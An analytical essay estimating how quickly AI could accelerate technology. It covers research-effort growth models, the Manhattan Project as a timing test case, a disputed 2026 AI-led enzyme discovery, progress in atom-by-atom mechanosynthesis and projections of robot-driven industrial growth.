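MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that, soon after AI matches human researchers, the world will make at least as much technological progress in ten years as it would in a century at the recent rate. They also calculate how much research this acceleration would take.

Their equation is

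*g* = *a* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *g* is the yearly growth of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. *λ* (lambda) is set at 0.75 because researchers are less efficient when they work in parallel, and *β* (beta) is set at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. With 4% more researchers every year, technology grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

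To make technology grow ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

They expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The equation converts this into more than 300 years of progress. A later passage gives a ten billion-fold increase without further growth in training runs. This doesn't match the ten million in their table, but both figures are far above 620.

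MacAskill and Moorhouse then add physical work to the calculation, which so far has counted only thinking. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, roughly the shares of labour and other costs in research spending. If physical inputs don't increase, the initial jump in thinking has to be 3.7 times as large as before, and its growth afterwards 43% faster. To be safe, they allow for a 10,000-fold increase in thinking over the decade, which is still well below the ten-million-fold increase they expect.

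The result depends on how they combine thinking and laboratories. They use a weighted geometric mean, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With ten million times as much thinking and the same laboratories, their formula gives about 80,000 times as much effective research. A harmonic mean with the same weights gives only 3.3 times as much. Jones's evidence favours something close to the harmonic mean. If that is right, no amount of extra thinking could produce a century of progress in a decade unless physical work also sped up.

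MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise part of this problem in a footnote, which gives an alternative calculation they credit to Trammell. In this calculation, researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, then have less and less to do while they wait for experiments. The growth rate of technology therefore rises with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, even if ideas do not get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then seems unclear, especially once they account for ideas getting harder to find.

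They still expect the acceleration because experiments and simulations would improve and companies would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. AIs could first direct human workers in these laboratories and later use robots. AIs could also master many fields at once and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem.

They also argue that average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. This is a fair defence of their claim about technology in general, but a century of progress in mathematics may not do much to speed up the development of a machine that needs slow experiments in materials science. They allow for a fixed delay of a few years before more research effort produces new technology. That delay would barely change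 a forecast for the century, but it could exceed the whole interval in the fastest forecasts.

### The case for a much smaller gain

Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments that laboratories can run to limit progress in most sciences. The United States has about 146,000 medical scientists. If the quality of ideas stayed the same, running ten times as many experiments would require roughly 1.4 million people, who would need training in at least the basic procedures. They would also need new buildings, which typically take a year or two to construct.

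A smaller increase would be much easier. Doubling the number of experiments would take about 146,000 more people, and doubling the speed of physical work would be enough to cut the evenly split 20-year programme to about five years. A government could also move scientists from other fields to the one it cared about. The estimate is therefore more discouraging for medicine as a whole than for a single project that gets priority for people and equipment.

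Inference Magazine accepts that better ideas might reduce the number of experiments, and that very intelligent systems might find more shortcuts like AlphaFold. It is less hopeful about chip manufacturing research, which depends on the unwritten know-how that Lee describes. Firms also keep their methods secret, and the process has so many steps that nobody can see all of it clearly.

Some gains need no new laboratories. In a 2018 survey of 11,167 lead researchers in the United States, administrative work took up 44.3% of their time. If AI did all of it, they would have about 1.8 times as many hours for research, but Inference Magazine warns that funders might respond by asking for more reports.

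### What the Manhattan Project waited for

The Manhattan Project is a useful test case because it produced a decisive technology with almost unlimited money and many of the world's best physicists. It officially began in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, 35 months later.

The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, more than four-fifths of it on two industrial sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received about 4%. Spending is only indirect evidence of where the time went, but the dates also suggest that production took much of it. Construction of the first large reactor at Hanford began in October 1943, and the reactor started operating in September 1944. The first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945, and the first bomb test followed five months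 later.

Suppose a superintelligent AI had given the project every design in August 1942, and construction had begun at once and gone at its historical speed. It took 21 months to get from breaking ground at Hanford to the test, so the bomb would have been ready in 21 months instead of 35, about 1.7 times as fast.

Knowledge might have saved more than this suggests. The project built several kinds of uranium plant because nobody knew which would work, and an AI that knew could have put all the workers and materials into the best one. But much of the missing knowledge could not have come from thought alone. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, but the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. They had to guess how readily uranium-235 splits, because nobody had separated enough of it to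 measure.

Plutonium caused a similar delay. Los Alamos at first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its scientists measured plutonium from a small reactor at Oak Ridge and found that it split spontaneously too often for this to work, so they had to switch to a much harder design. They could not have measured this before the reactor existed. A better theorist might have predicted the problem, but would still have needed a sample to find out how serious it was.

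The Soviet Union comes close to a real version of the thought experiment. Its spies supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and it tested its first bomb, largely a copy, in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The comparison is imperfect because the country was recovering from a devastating war and had little uranium, but it clearly still needed mines, reactors and chemical plants even with the design.

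In MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration of a century of progress in a decade, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. They use this to show how little time leaders would have to make decisions, not as an engineering estimate. To meet that schedule, the physical work would have had to speed up about as much as the thinking. Hanford's builders would have had to finish the reactor in about five weeks instead of nearly a year.

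The project also shows that urgency can shorten physical work considerably. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders built plants before the science behind them was complete. Engineers at Hanford built their reactor with room for extra fuel. Soon after it started, an unexpected by-product shut down the reaction, and they would have had to rebuild the reactor if it hadn't had room for more fuel. An AI could likewise use extra material to avoid another round of design.

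The bomb is less informative about a technology that needs no large plant, such as a self-copying machine built in a laboratory. The time to develop such a technology would depend mainly on the number of experimental steps.

### The enzyme search of 2026

Laboratory results from the newest AI systems could replace some of these assumptions, but they rarely include how long the whole project took, let alone how long it would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) gives a figure for one stage of a biology project. It announced the first results from a biology laboratory the company set up that year. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, found the genes for an unusual group of enzymes in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The genes lie next to repeated stretches of DNA, as in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

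Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists told Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A group of 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeated pattern.

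Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means four weeks to three months, the agents were about 30 to 100 times as fast in elapsed time. They achieved this by working in parallel, running for almost 20,000 hours in total, about as long as one person works in ten years. The comparison relies on the company's estimate, since no scientist was timed doing the same search.

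Only the search was a task for computers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic says human scientists perform all the work in its laboratory. The company formed the research group in the spring and announced the discovery on 23 September, so the project took at most about half a year. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was spent on experiments. If the search would otherwise have taken a month of a two-year project, finishing it in a day would shorten the project by only about 4%.

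Claude's contribution is also in dispute. Anthropic had said that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in his research, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its results with the model.

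Whether the agents were influenced by results from Mestre's team affects the timing as well as the credit. The team had studied the enzymes for four years. If any of its results influenced the agents, part of those four years counts toward the time the discovery took. If the agents worked independently, the discovery took 21 hours, but comparing that with four years would still be misleading, because a team that studies a system for years does much more than find it in a database.

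Anthropic has not yet published the work in a peer-reviewed journal, and its researchers do not know what the enzymes do. In Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results very interesting but says they do not demonstrate gene editing. To find out whether the enzymes can edit genes, scientists will have to make them, put them into cells and wait for the results.

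## Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

People who expect a superintelligent AI to need few experiments often cite molecular nanotechnology as an example. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and chemical bonds, so a good enough calculation could in principle replace the laboratory. People have argued for years about whether it could in practice, and recent experiments provide some evidence.

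### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix molecules that collide at random, and choose conditions in which enough of the collisions give the right product. Drexler proposed holding each reactive molecule in a tiny mechanical arm and pressing it against the spot where it should bond. Researchers call this positional assembly, or mechanosynthesis.

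The arm has to be stiff because heat makes it vibrate. If it behaves like a spring, its typical error in position is

*σ* = √(*k*T / *k*ₛ),

where *k*T is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature and *k*ₛ is the stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would reliably reach the right one. An arm 100 times softer would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. This is why Drexler's more advanced designs use diamond-like materials instead of soft molecules such as proteins.

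A single arm would be too slow to make a useful amount of material. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Drexler proposed having the machines build more machines. In *Engines of Creation* he imagines one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be nearly 70 billion of them after ten hours. *Nanosystems* describes a factory in which small machines make parts and larger ones join them. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity and cooling to turn simple gases such as propane or acetylene into diamond-like products.

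Drexler also argued that people can design things before they have the tools to build them. Through exploratory engineering, they could have designs for a whole factory ready when the first assembler works, and products might then follow very quickly. AI strengthens this argument because it could do an enormous amount of design work during the first experiments. But finished designs shorten only the stages after the first tool is built, and they may depend on parts that don't behave as the designers expected.

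### Which kinds of nanotechnology would be decisive

The word "nanotechnology" now covers almost any research on things between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Manufacturers make most nanomaterials, such as fine particles and carbon nanotubes, in bulk by ordinary chemical methods. These materials can improve batteries or coatings, but they don't build anything, so they would not be decisive.

Biological machines are closer to what Drexler had in mind. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in an exact order, which shows that molecular machines can assemble precise products. Researchers can also fold DNA into cubes and flasks. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, reports that one team used a DNA robot to target tumours in mice. Such machines work with a limited range of soft materials. They could help build the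 first harder machines, but would not by themselves let a country outgrow its rivals. Several commenters on titotal's investigation replied that engineered bacteria might be deadly enough to make diamond machines unnecessary. That danger needs a separate forecast because it depends on different research.

A factory that could cheaply copy itself and make many other products would be decisive. One proposed threshold is a system that produces its own weight in goods within three days, at no more than $1,000 a kilogram. If those goods could include more factories, one kilogram of machinery could grow to about a million tonnes in 90 days, with enough raw material and power. Laboratory instruments that place single atoms are still very far from this.

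### From placing atoms to a molecular factory

The route from current instruments to such a factory has roughly six stages. The table separates the work that AI could do mostly through design from the work that needs a laboratory.

| Stage | Mainly a design problem | Needs laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable placement of atoms | Choosing tools and the order of steps | Finding out which bonds form and break, and how often steps fail |
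| Parts | Finding rigid shapes that a tool can build one step at a time | Seeing and correcting mistakes, including those below the surface |
| Devices, such as bearings and motors | Making parts fit and move | Measuring friction, wear and unwanted sticking |
| First assembler | Arranging the devices and controlling them | Joining the devices and finding out why they fail |
| Replication | Making sure the machine can build every part it contains | Supplying pure materials and testing whether the copies work |
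| Scale | Planning the flow of materials, power and heat | Keeping huge numbers of machines running |

AI could probably save the most time on designing devices and factory layouts. When parts are large, rigid, and move slowly enough not to break chemical bonds, engineers can simulate them with fairly little computation. Placing atoms is harder to predict because it consists of making and breaking bonds.

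A shortage of raw materials could also limit replication. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-replicating microscopic machines, points out that a machine made largely of a rare material would struggle to find more of it outside controlled environments. Lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria in the same way. A factory supplied with purified gas would avoid this problem but would depend on its supplier.

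### Why the first attempt on diamond failed

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who led the Nanofactory Collaboration, set out in the early 2000s to build a factory that could make diamond-like products. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. The blogger titotal recounts that they expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. They received less money than they wanted.

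Almost all of the group's published work was theoretical. One paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool is too small to grip and release the atoms, so it has to hold them with a chemical bond, bond them to the surface, and then pull away so that its own bond to them breaks rather than the new one. In the group's simulations, a tool containing germanium failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tools that met could also fuse, and a tool that touched the hydrogen on another would become useless.

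Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the project's only experimental team. His team gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is extremely difficult to image. Apparently only one group had ever seen its atoms clearly, and without such images nobody could tell whether a transfer had worked. The team switched to silicon and operated an atomic switch by mechanical force. The calculations about the best tool for diamond were of little practical use because they had not addressed the imaging problem. In 2023 titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead".

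### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

That description is now out of date, at least for mechanosynthesis in general. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has placed carbon atoms on silicon by mechanical force. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, a private firm, have helped fund the work.

The company uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes it hard to repeat a chemical reaction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversed setup, in which the probe is a flat silicon crystal and tall molecules standing on the surface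 below it serve as both the sharp tips and the tools. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top, with an iodine atom as a protective cap.

To use a tool, the researchers raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves a very reactive end. They then set the voltage to zero, line the tool up with a chosen atom on the probe and bring the two together. In the first test, the tool pulled off a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

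Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add atoms. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon so that carbon could bond there. The tool then delivered a pair of carbon atoms to the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. With nine deliveries they made an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four atoms, which nobody had reported on silicon before. The patterns lasted for days, and some for weeks, at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

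The tool was much less reliable on silicon without the protective hydrogen. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To design a tool for removing silicon, the researchers replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). The team removed about ten atoms in sequence. They sometimes also removed a loose atom left by an earlier step, which is a simple form of error correction.

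The results are impressive, but they belong to the first of the six stages. All three papers are preprints from one company, and the largest structures contain a few dozen atoms at most. Each tool molecule transfers its cargo once, and then the researchers move to a new one. Nobody has used the method to build a bearing or a motor.

Reliability also has to improve enormously. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps all succeed without repairs is *pⁿ*. At 93%, ten steps would all succeed about half the time, and 100 steps less than once in 1,000 attempts. The record of 163 removals without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 2%. Even if only one step in a million failed, 63% of parts requiring a million steps would contain a mistake. Speed is another problem. At an illustrative rate of one step a minute, such a part would take nearly two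 years to build. A factory therefore needs fast machines, many of them working in parallel, and a way to find and repair errors.

### Proteins as an alternative

Drexler expected the first generation of nanotechnology to use engineered proteins, which could help build stiffer machines. This route begins with molecules that cells and commercial laboratories can already make in large numbers. AI that predicts and designs protein shapes has made the route more promising.

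The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding related work through its £50 million *Universal Fabricators* programme, which supports 11 teams that want to use proteins to assemble inorganic and composite materials. In its 2026 *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals*, ARIA asked for ways to control this assembly with engineered proteins, together with fields and flows in a reactor, and to make materials that nobody can yet mass-produce. According to ARIA, investment in engineered proteins has so far gone almost entirely into drugs and enzymes.

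If the programme succeeds, it could give later researchers useful materials and methods, but it does not aim to build a machine that places atoms one by one or a factory that copies itself. A protein can guide crystals as they grow in a liquid without holding each molecule in a chosen position. The programme is therefore better evidence of growing interest in building with proteins than of progress towards Drexler's factory.

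### The fast route

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology through ordinary commercial laboratories. In his example, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and has somebody mix the results. The mixture forms a crude device that takes instructions from sound waves and works a little like a ribosome. Each device then builds a better one until the AI has diamond-like machines. When Yudkowsky described this in 2008, some laboratories already promised delivery within 72 hours.

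His defence relies partly on the history of protein folding. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold later did so without being superintelligent. His scenario also needed less than AlphaFold achieved, because the AI could choose unusual proteins whose folding was especially easy to predict.

Critics answer that AlphaFold depended on a database that now contains hundreds of thousands of measured protein structures. No comparable collection exists for molecular machine parts or the reactions that would make them. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't fully explain how it will behave when mixed with others. Engineers can design a new circuit board that works the first time only because they know exactly how each chip and resistor behaves. titotal adds that a soft protein arm would not solve the chemical problems of building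 with diamond, such as tools that stick together, and might be worse than an arm under precise computer control.

A commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company expects the technology to take years of laboratory work, whether people or AIs do it. The commenter reports that simulations often took days or weeks and still failed to match the company's experiments. Much of the dispute therefore depends on why these simulations are so difficult.

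### What simulations cost

Quantum mechanics gives equations for how electrons behave, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. If each extra electron doubled the computation, a computer a million times as powerful could handle only 20 more electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations for which the computation grows only as a power of the system size, *N*. The table shows three common ones.

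| Method | Growth in cost | Cost of doubling the system | How much larger a system a million times the computing power allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster, a highly accurate method | *N*⁷ | 128 times | 7 times |
| Density functional theory | *N*³ | 8 times | 100 times |
| Molecular mechanics | *N*² | 4 times | 1,000 times |

Molecular mechanics treats atoms as balls and chemical bonds roughly as springs. It works for large parts whose bonds stay intact, but its standard forms cannot describe a reaction. Density functional theory calculates the energy of a molecule from the density of its electrons. It approximates part of how electrons affect each other, so it can give the wrong answer when two outcomes have nearly the same energy. Its simplest forms also miss much of the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules that is important when molecular parts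 slide past each other.

The company founder overstates the problem in places. Chemists routinely use coupled cluster, one of the accurate methods, on molecules with a dozen or more atoms, though the founder claims that such methods could handle nothing larger than a helium atom. Corrections for the van der Waals force also exist, and Cowie and colleagues used one. However, coupled cluster becomes less reliable when bonds stretch and break, as they do in mechanosynthesis. No accurate method can simulate a whole tool, its surroundings and a long sequence of moves with a practical amount of computing.

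Simulating longer periods also takes more computation, because a detailed simulation of moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A single millisecond takes a trillion steps. Researchers can avoid some of this computation by calculating the energy at only a few positions along the tool's path, but they may then miss an unexpected movement of the atoms.

The Canadian experiments show why calculations need to be tested. When the tool pulls away from the silicon, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond is likely to break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the first takes 5.200 electronvolts to break and the second takes 5.139. If this small difference had decided the outcome, the silicon bond would have broken first and the carbon would have stayed on the tool. In practice, the carbon nearly always moved to the surface. A fuller simulation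 of the moving tool did predict this, but without the experiment nobody would have known which calculation to trust.

The redesigned tool had a much wider margin. Blue and colleagues calculated that its carbon–carbon bond takes 5.488 electronvolts to break, about 0.3 more than the silicon–carbon bond. They expected the carbon to stay on the tool and pull out silicon, and it did so every time. A designer can therefore make up for imprecise calculations by choosing reactions in which the intended outcome has a wide energy margin. This supports Yudkowsky's side, because an AI would need only enough predictable reactions to build something useful, not the ability to predict every possible reaction.

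A whole factory, though, might need many kinds of reaction, and nobody knows how many have such wide margins. Surfaces can also rearrange by themselves. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps formed a new pair in the space between the rows. In one larger pattern, the atoms seemed to rearrange during a scan, perhaps because of the microscope's electric field. A long building sequence would have to allow for many such changes.

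### Whether AI models can replace the calculations

Researchers now train AI models to imitate quantum calculations. A trained model can estimate the forces on atoms with far less computation than the original method, and the amount of computation often grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. This largely solves the problem of size, but not necessarily that of accuracy, because a model trained on density functional theory will learn its errors too.

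A developer could instead train the model on accurate calculations for small groups of atoms. This is promising for mechanosynthesis, because the atoms that react are few and close together. Cowie and colleagues already do something similar, using a more detailed method for the reacting atoms and one that needs less computation for their surroundings. But the model may fail on a structure unlike any in its training data. The company founder accepts that one published model, trained on crystals, later worked surprisingly well for liquids and gases, but objects that nobody can tell whether such a model works for an unfamiliar machine without testing it.

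People on Yudkowsky's side reply that a superintelligence could check quick calculations against computationally intensive ones, find patterns in existing data that people have missed, and use the intensive methods only for basic parts. It could then combine those parts in simpler simulations, much as engineers design circuits without simulating every electron. One participant asked whether 10,000 of the best human scientists could design nanotechnology if they had a billion years to think, limited computing power and practically no experiments. The participant guessed that they would have a 40% chance and that a superintelligence might do better. The company founder thought the scientists would certainly fail, and compared their task to spending a billion years guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

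The comparison with hidden fingers is too pessimistic, because the laws of physics can be used to predict a lot about molecules but not which fingers somebody will choose. But the evidence favours the critics on whether a complete first design would work without any feedback. Moriarty's team learned in the laboratory that diamond was nearly impossible to image, and the Canadian team needed experiments to find out which of two almost equal bonds would break. A superintelligence might have avoided both problems by choosing easier materials, but it could still be wrong in thousands of other places when designing a complete factory.

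This does not show that the work must take many years, because better-chosen experiments could reduce the number of rounds. The company founder once objected that no laboratory was doing the relevant research, but one now is. That laboratory has also recorded several hundred attempted transfers, which is the kind of data critics say AI lacks, though the protein database is far larger.

Neither side has produced a defensible count of how many rounds of design and testing the protein route would need. If it needed 100 rounds, one after another, and a laboratory took two weeks to make and test each design, the work would take almost four years. Engineers have built a machine that turns emailed DNA code into proteins in one or two days, a job that used to take weeks or months. If the AI could finish every round in three days, including the tests, 100 rounds would take ten months and 1,000 rounds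 would take more than eight years.

### Estimates of when it will arrive

The published estimates differ by more than a century, partly because they rest on different assumptions about AI. The table leaves out predictions in which nanotechnology is only one example among many.

| Estimate | What it gives | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2000s | First three steps by 2023, commercial factories by 2030 | A plan for human researchers |
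| Robin Hanson, an economist, 2013 | Roughly 100 to 300 years | No separate figure for advanced AI |
| A researcher with a relevant doctorate, 2022 | Median of about 2110 if the technology is possible | Includes the chance that transformative AI speeds up research |
| titotal, 2023 | At least 60 years, if it happens at all | Research continues at the rate of 2023 |

The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan was far too optimistic. But titotal's estimate is of little use for judging how long molecular nanotechnology would take once there is a superhuman AI researcher, because it is based on research not speeding up. For the next decade or so, titotal assumes no intelligence explosion and expects AI to help mainly with coding, calculations and parts of the experimental work. With much more advanced AI, titotal still expects delays from ordering parts, preparing samples and maintaining equipment,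 but gives no estimate in years.

The 2022 forecast is more useful because it gives a separate probability for each case. After the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work on the subject, the researcher put the chance that a complex molecular factory is possible at about 50%, and the chance that it would also be fast and cheap at 5% to 25%. The researcher gave 20% to 70% to a broader category that included less rigid machines with similar abilities, and guessed that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years, with $10 million to $100 million a year going into reasonably well-directed work.

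For the broader category, the researcher gave a 4% to 5% chance of arrival by 2040. About 1 to 2 percentage points of this covered nanotechnology arriving before transformative AI. The remaining 3 came from multiplying three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that the technology is possible, and a 40% chance that it would then follow before 2040. Someone who now thinks transformative AI is 80% likely by 2040 but keeps the other two guesses would get 16% instead of 3%. Earlier AI would also leave more time before 2040, which should raise the 40%.

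That 40% implies a median wait of roughly eight years from transformative AI to nanotechnology, if transformative AI typically arrives six years before 2040 and nanotechnology has a constant yearly chance of arriving after that. The median would be about four years if the typical gap were three years, and almost 14 if it were ten. These figures apply only if the technology is possible, and they count from transformative AI, which may come later than a superhuman AI researcher. The researcher who supplied the 40% called it speculative.

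## How fast automated industry could grow

A country that outgrew its rivals with familiar robots would not have to wait for nanotechnology. Once AI can control the machines well, how long this route takes depends mainly on how fast ordinary industry can copy itself. That speed is easier to estimate than the time to nanotechnology, because governments publish detailed figures on what factories buy, own and produce.

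### From AI managers to robot factories

In a rough 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast automated industry could grow. They point out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as the AI is trained, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. They divide the growth into three phases. AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs only better AI. Robot factories come next, followed by nanotechnology, whose very small machines are quicker to build than robots of ordinary size.

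While people still do the physical work, they could wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them in real time. AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double each worker's output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better management might triple output. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10. According to Forethought, output could rise tenfold within a few years.

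Readers of Forethought's note disputed two of these factors. One pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to a factory job. Another thought the estimated gain from advice might be much too low, because a few workers may be many times better than the average. The estimate may also count some gains twice, because the best firms probably owe part of their lead to better workers, whom it counts separately. Another part of their lead probably comes from better machines, which advice cannot supply.

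### The first robot doublings

Once robots can do all physical work, their number can grow without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the robot population would at first double in about a year.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare its capital with its yearly output. American manufacturing's physical capital is worth about twice the value the industry adds in a year, so the industry would take about two years to produce as much capital as it already has. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management might make this two to four times faster.

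The other way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI in control, be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But to double the number of robots that quickly, companies would have to build new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

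The estimate of a year is less certain than the agreement between the two methods suggests. The appendix to Forethought's note concludes that the first doublings will probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

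Each doubling would take less time as manufacturers learned to make robots with less labour and material. In most industries, production has to double between one and five times before costs halve. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings, the number of robots doubles once a year for *n* years, then twice a year for *n*/2 years, and so on. The total time approaches 2*n* years. The table shows when the doubling time would fall to about six days.

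| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until robots double every six days | Increase in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 times |
| 3 | 5.9 | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 9.8 | 1 billion times |

This calculation assumes that everything the robots need becomes easier to make at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if one kind of factory or machine improves more slowly, it could hold back the rest.

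### Flies, rats and solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how short the doublings could eventually become by looking at living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, take about six weeks. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

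They also check whether growth would reach the Earth's physical limits first. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots companies had made by 2025. The table's slowest case reaches a doubling time of six days at about 100 trillion robots.

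Epoch AI considers biological comparisons weak evidence on their own. A fly, for example, grows from food that other organisms have made, and it does not need a chip factory. One reader of Forethought's note objected that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make more panels, which takes today's panels about a year. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a few days on sunlight alone, so no law of physics requires a year.

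The comparison could also be too pessimistic. Several readers asked why the fastest animals should set a limit for machines, since evolution was not a search for the fastest possible replicator. Engineers cannot work out how fast a car can go from a cheetah's top speed. To estimate how fast factories can multiply, we need to know what they are made of.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how fast automated industry could grow. He used input-output tables for the whole American economy, which list what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that AI and robots could do all human work but that production methods would otherwise stay the same. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much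 steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

The calculation looks for the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if people consume nothing. In simplified notation,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* is a list of what each of 398 industries produces in a year. *Ax* is the materials, power and services they use up, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at the rate *g*. The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* at which some mix of industries can meet all these needs.

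Suppose a single industry has factories worth $100 million, which make $60 million of new factories and machines a year after subtracting the cost of materials and repairs. If the new factories start producing immediately, the growth rate *g* is 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or 0.69 / 0.6, which is about 1.2 years.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Restaurants and shops would not contribute to growth, so this economy would not invest in them.

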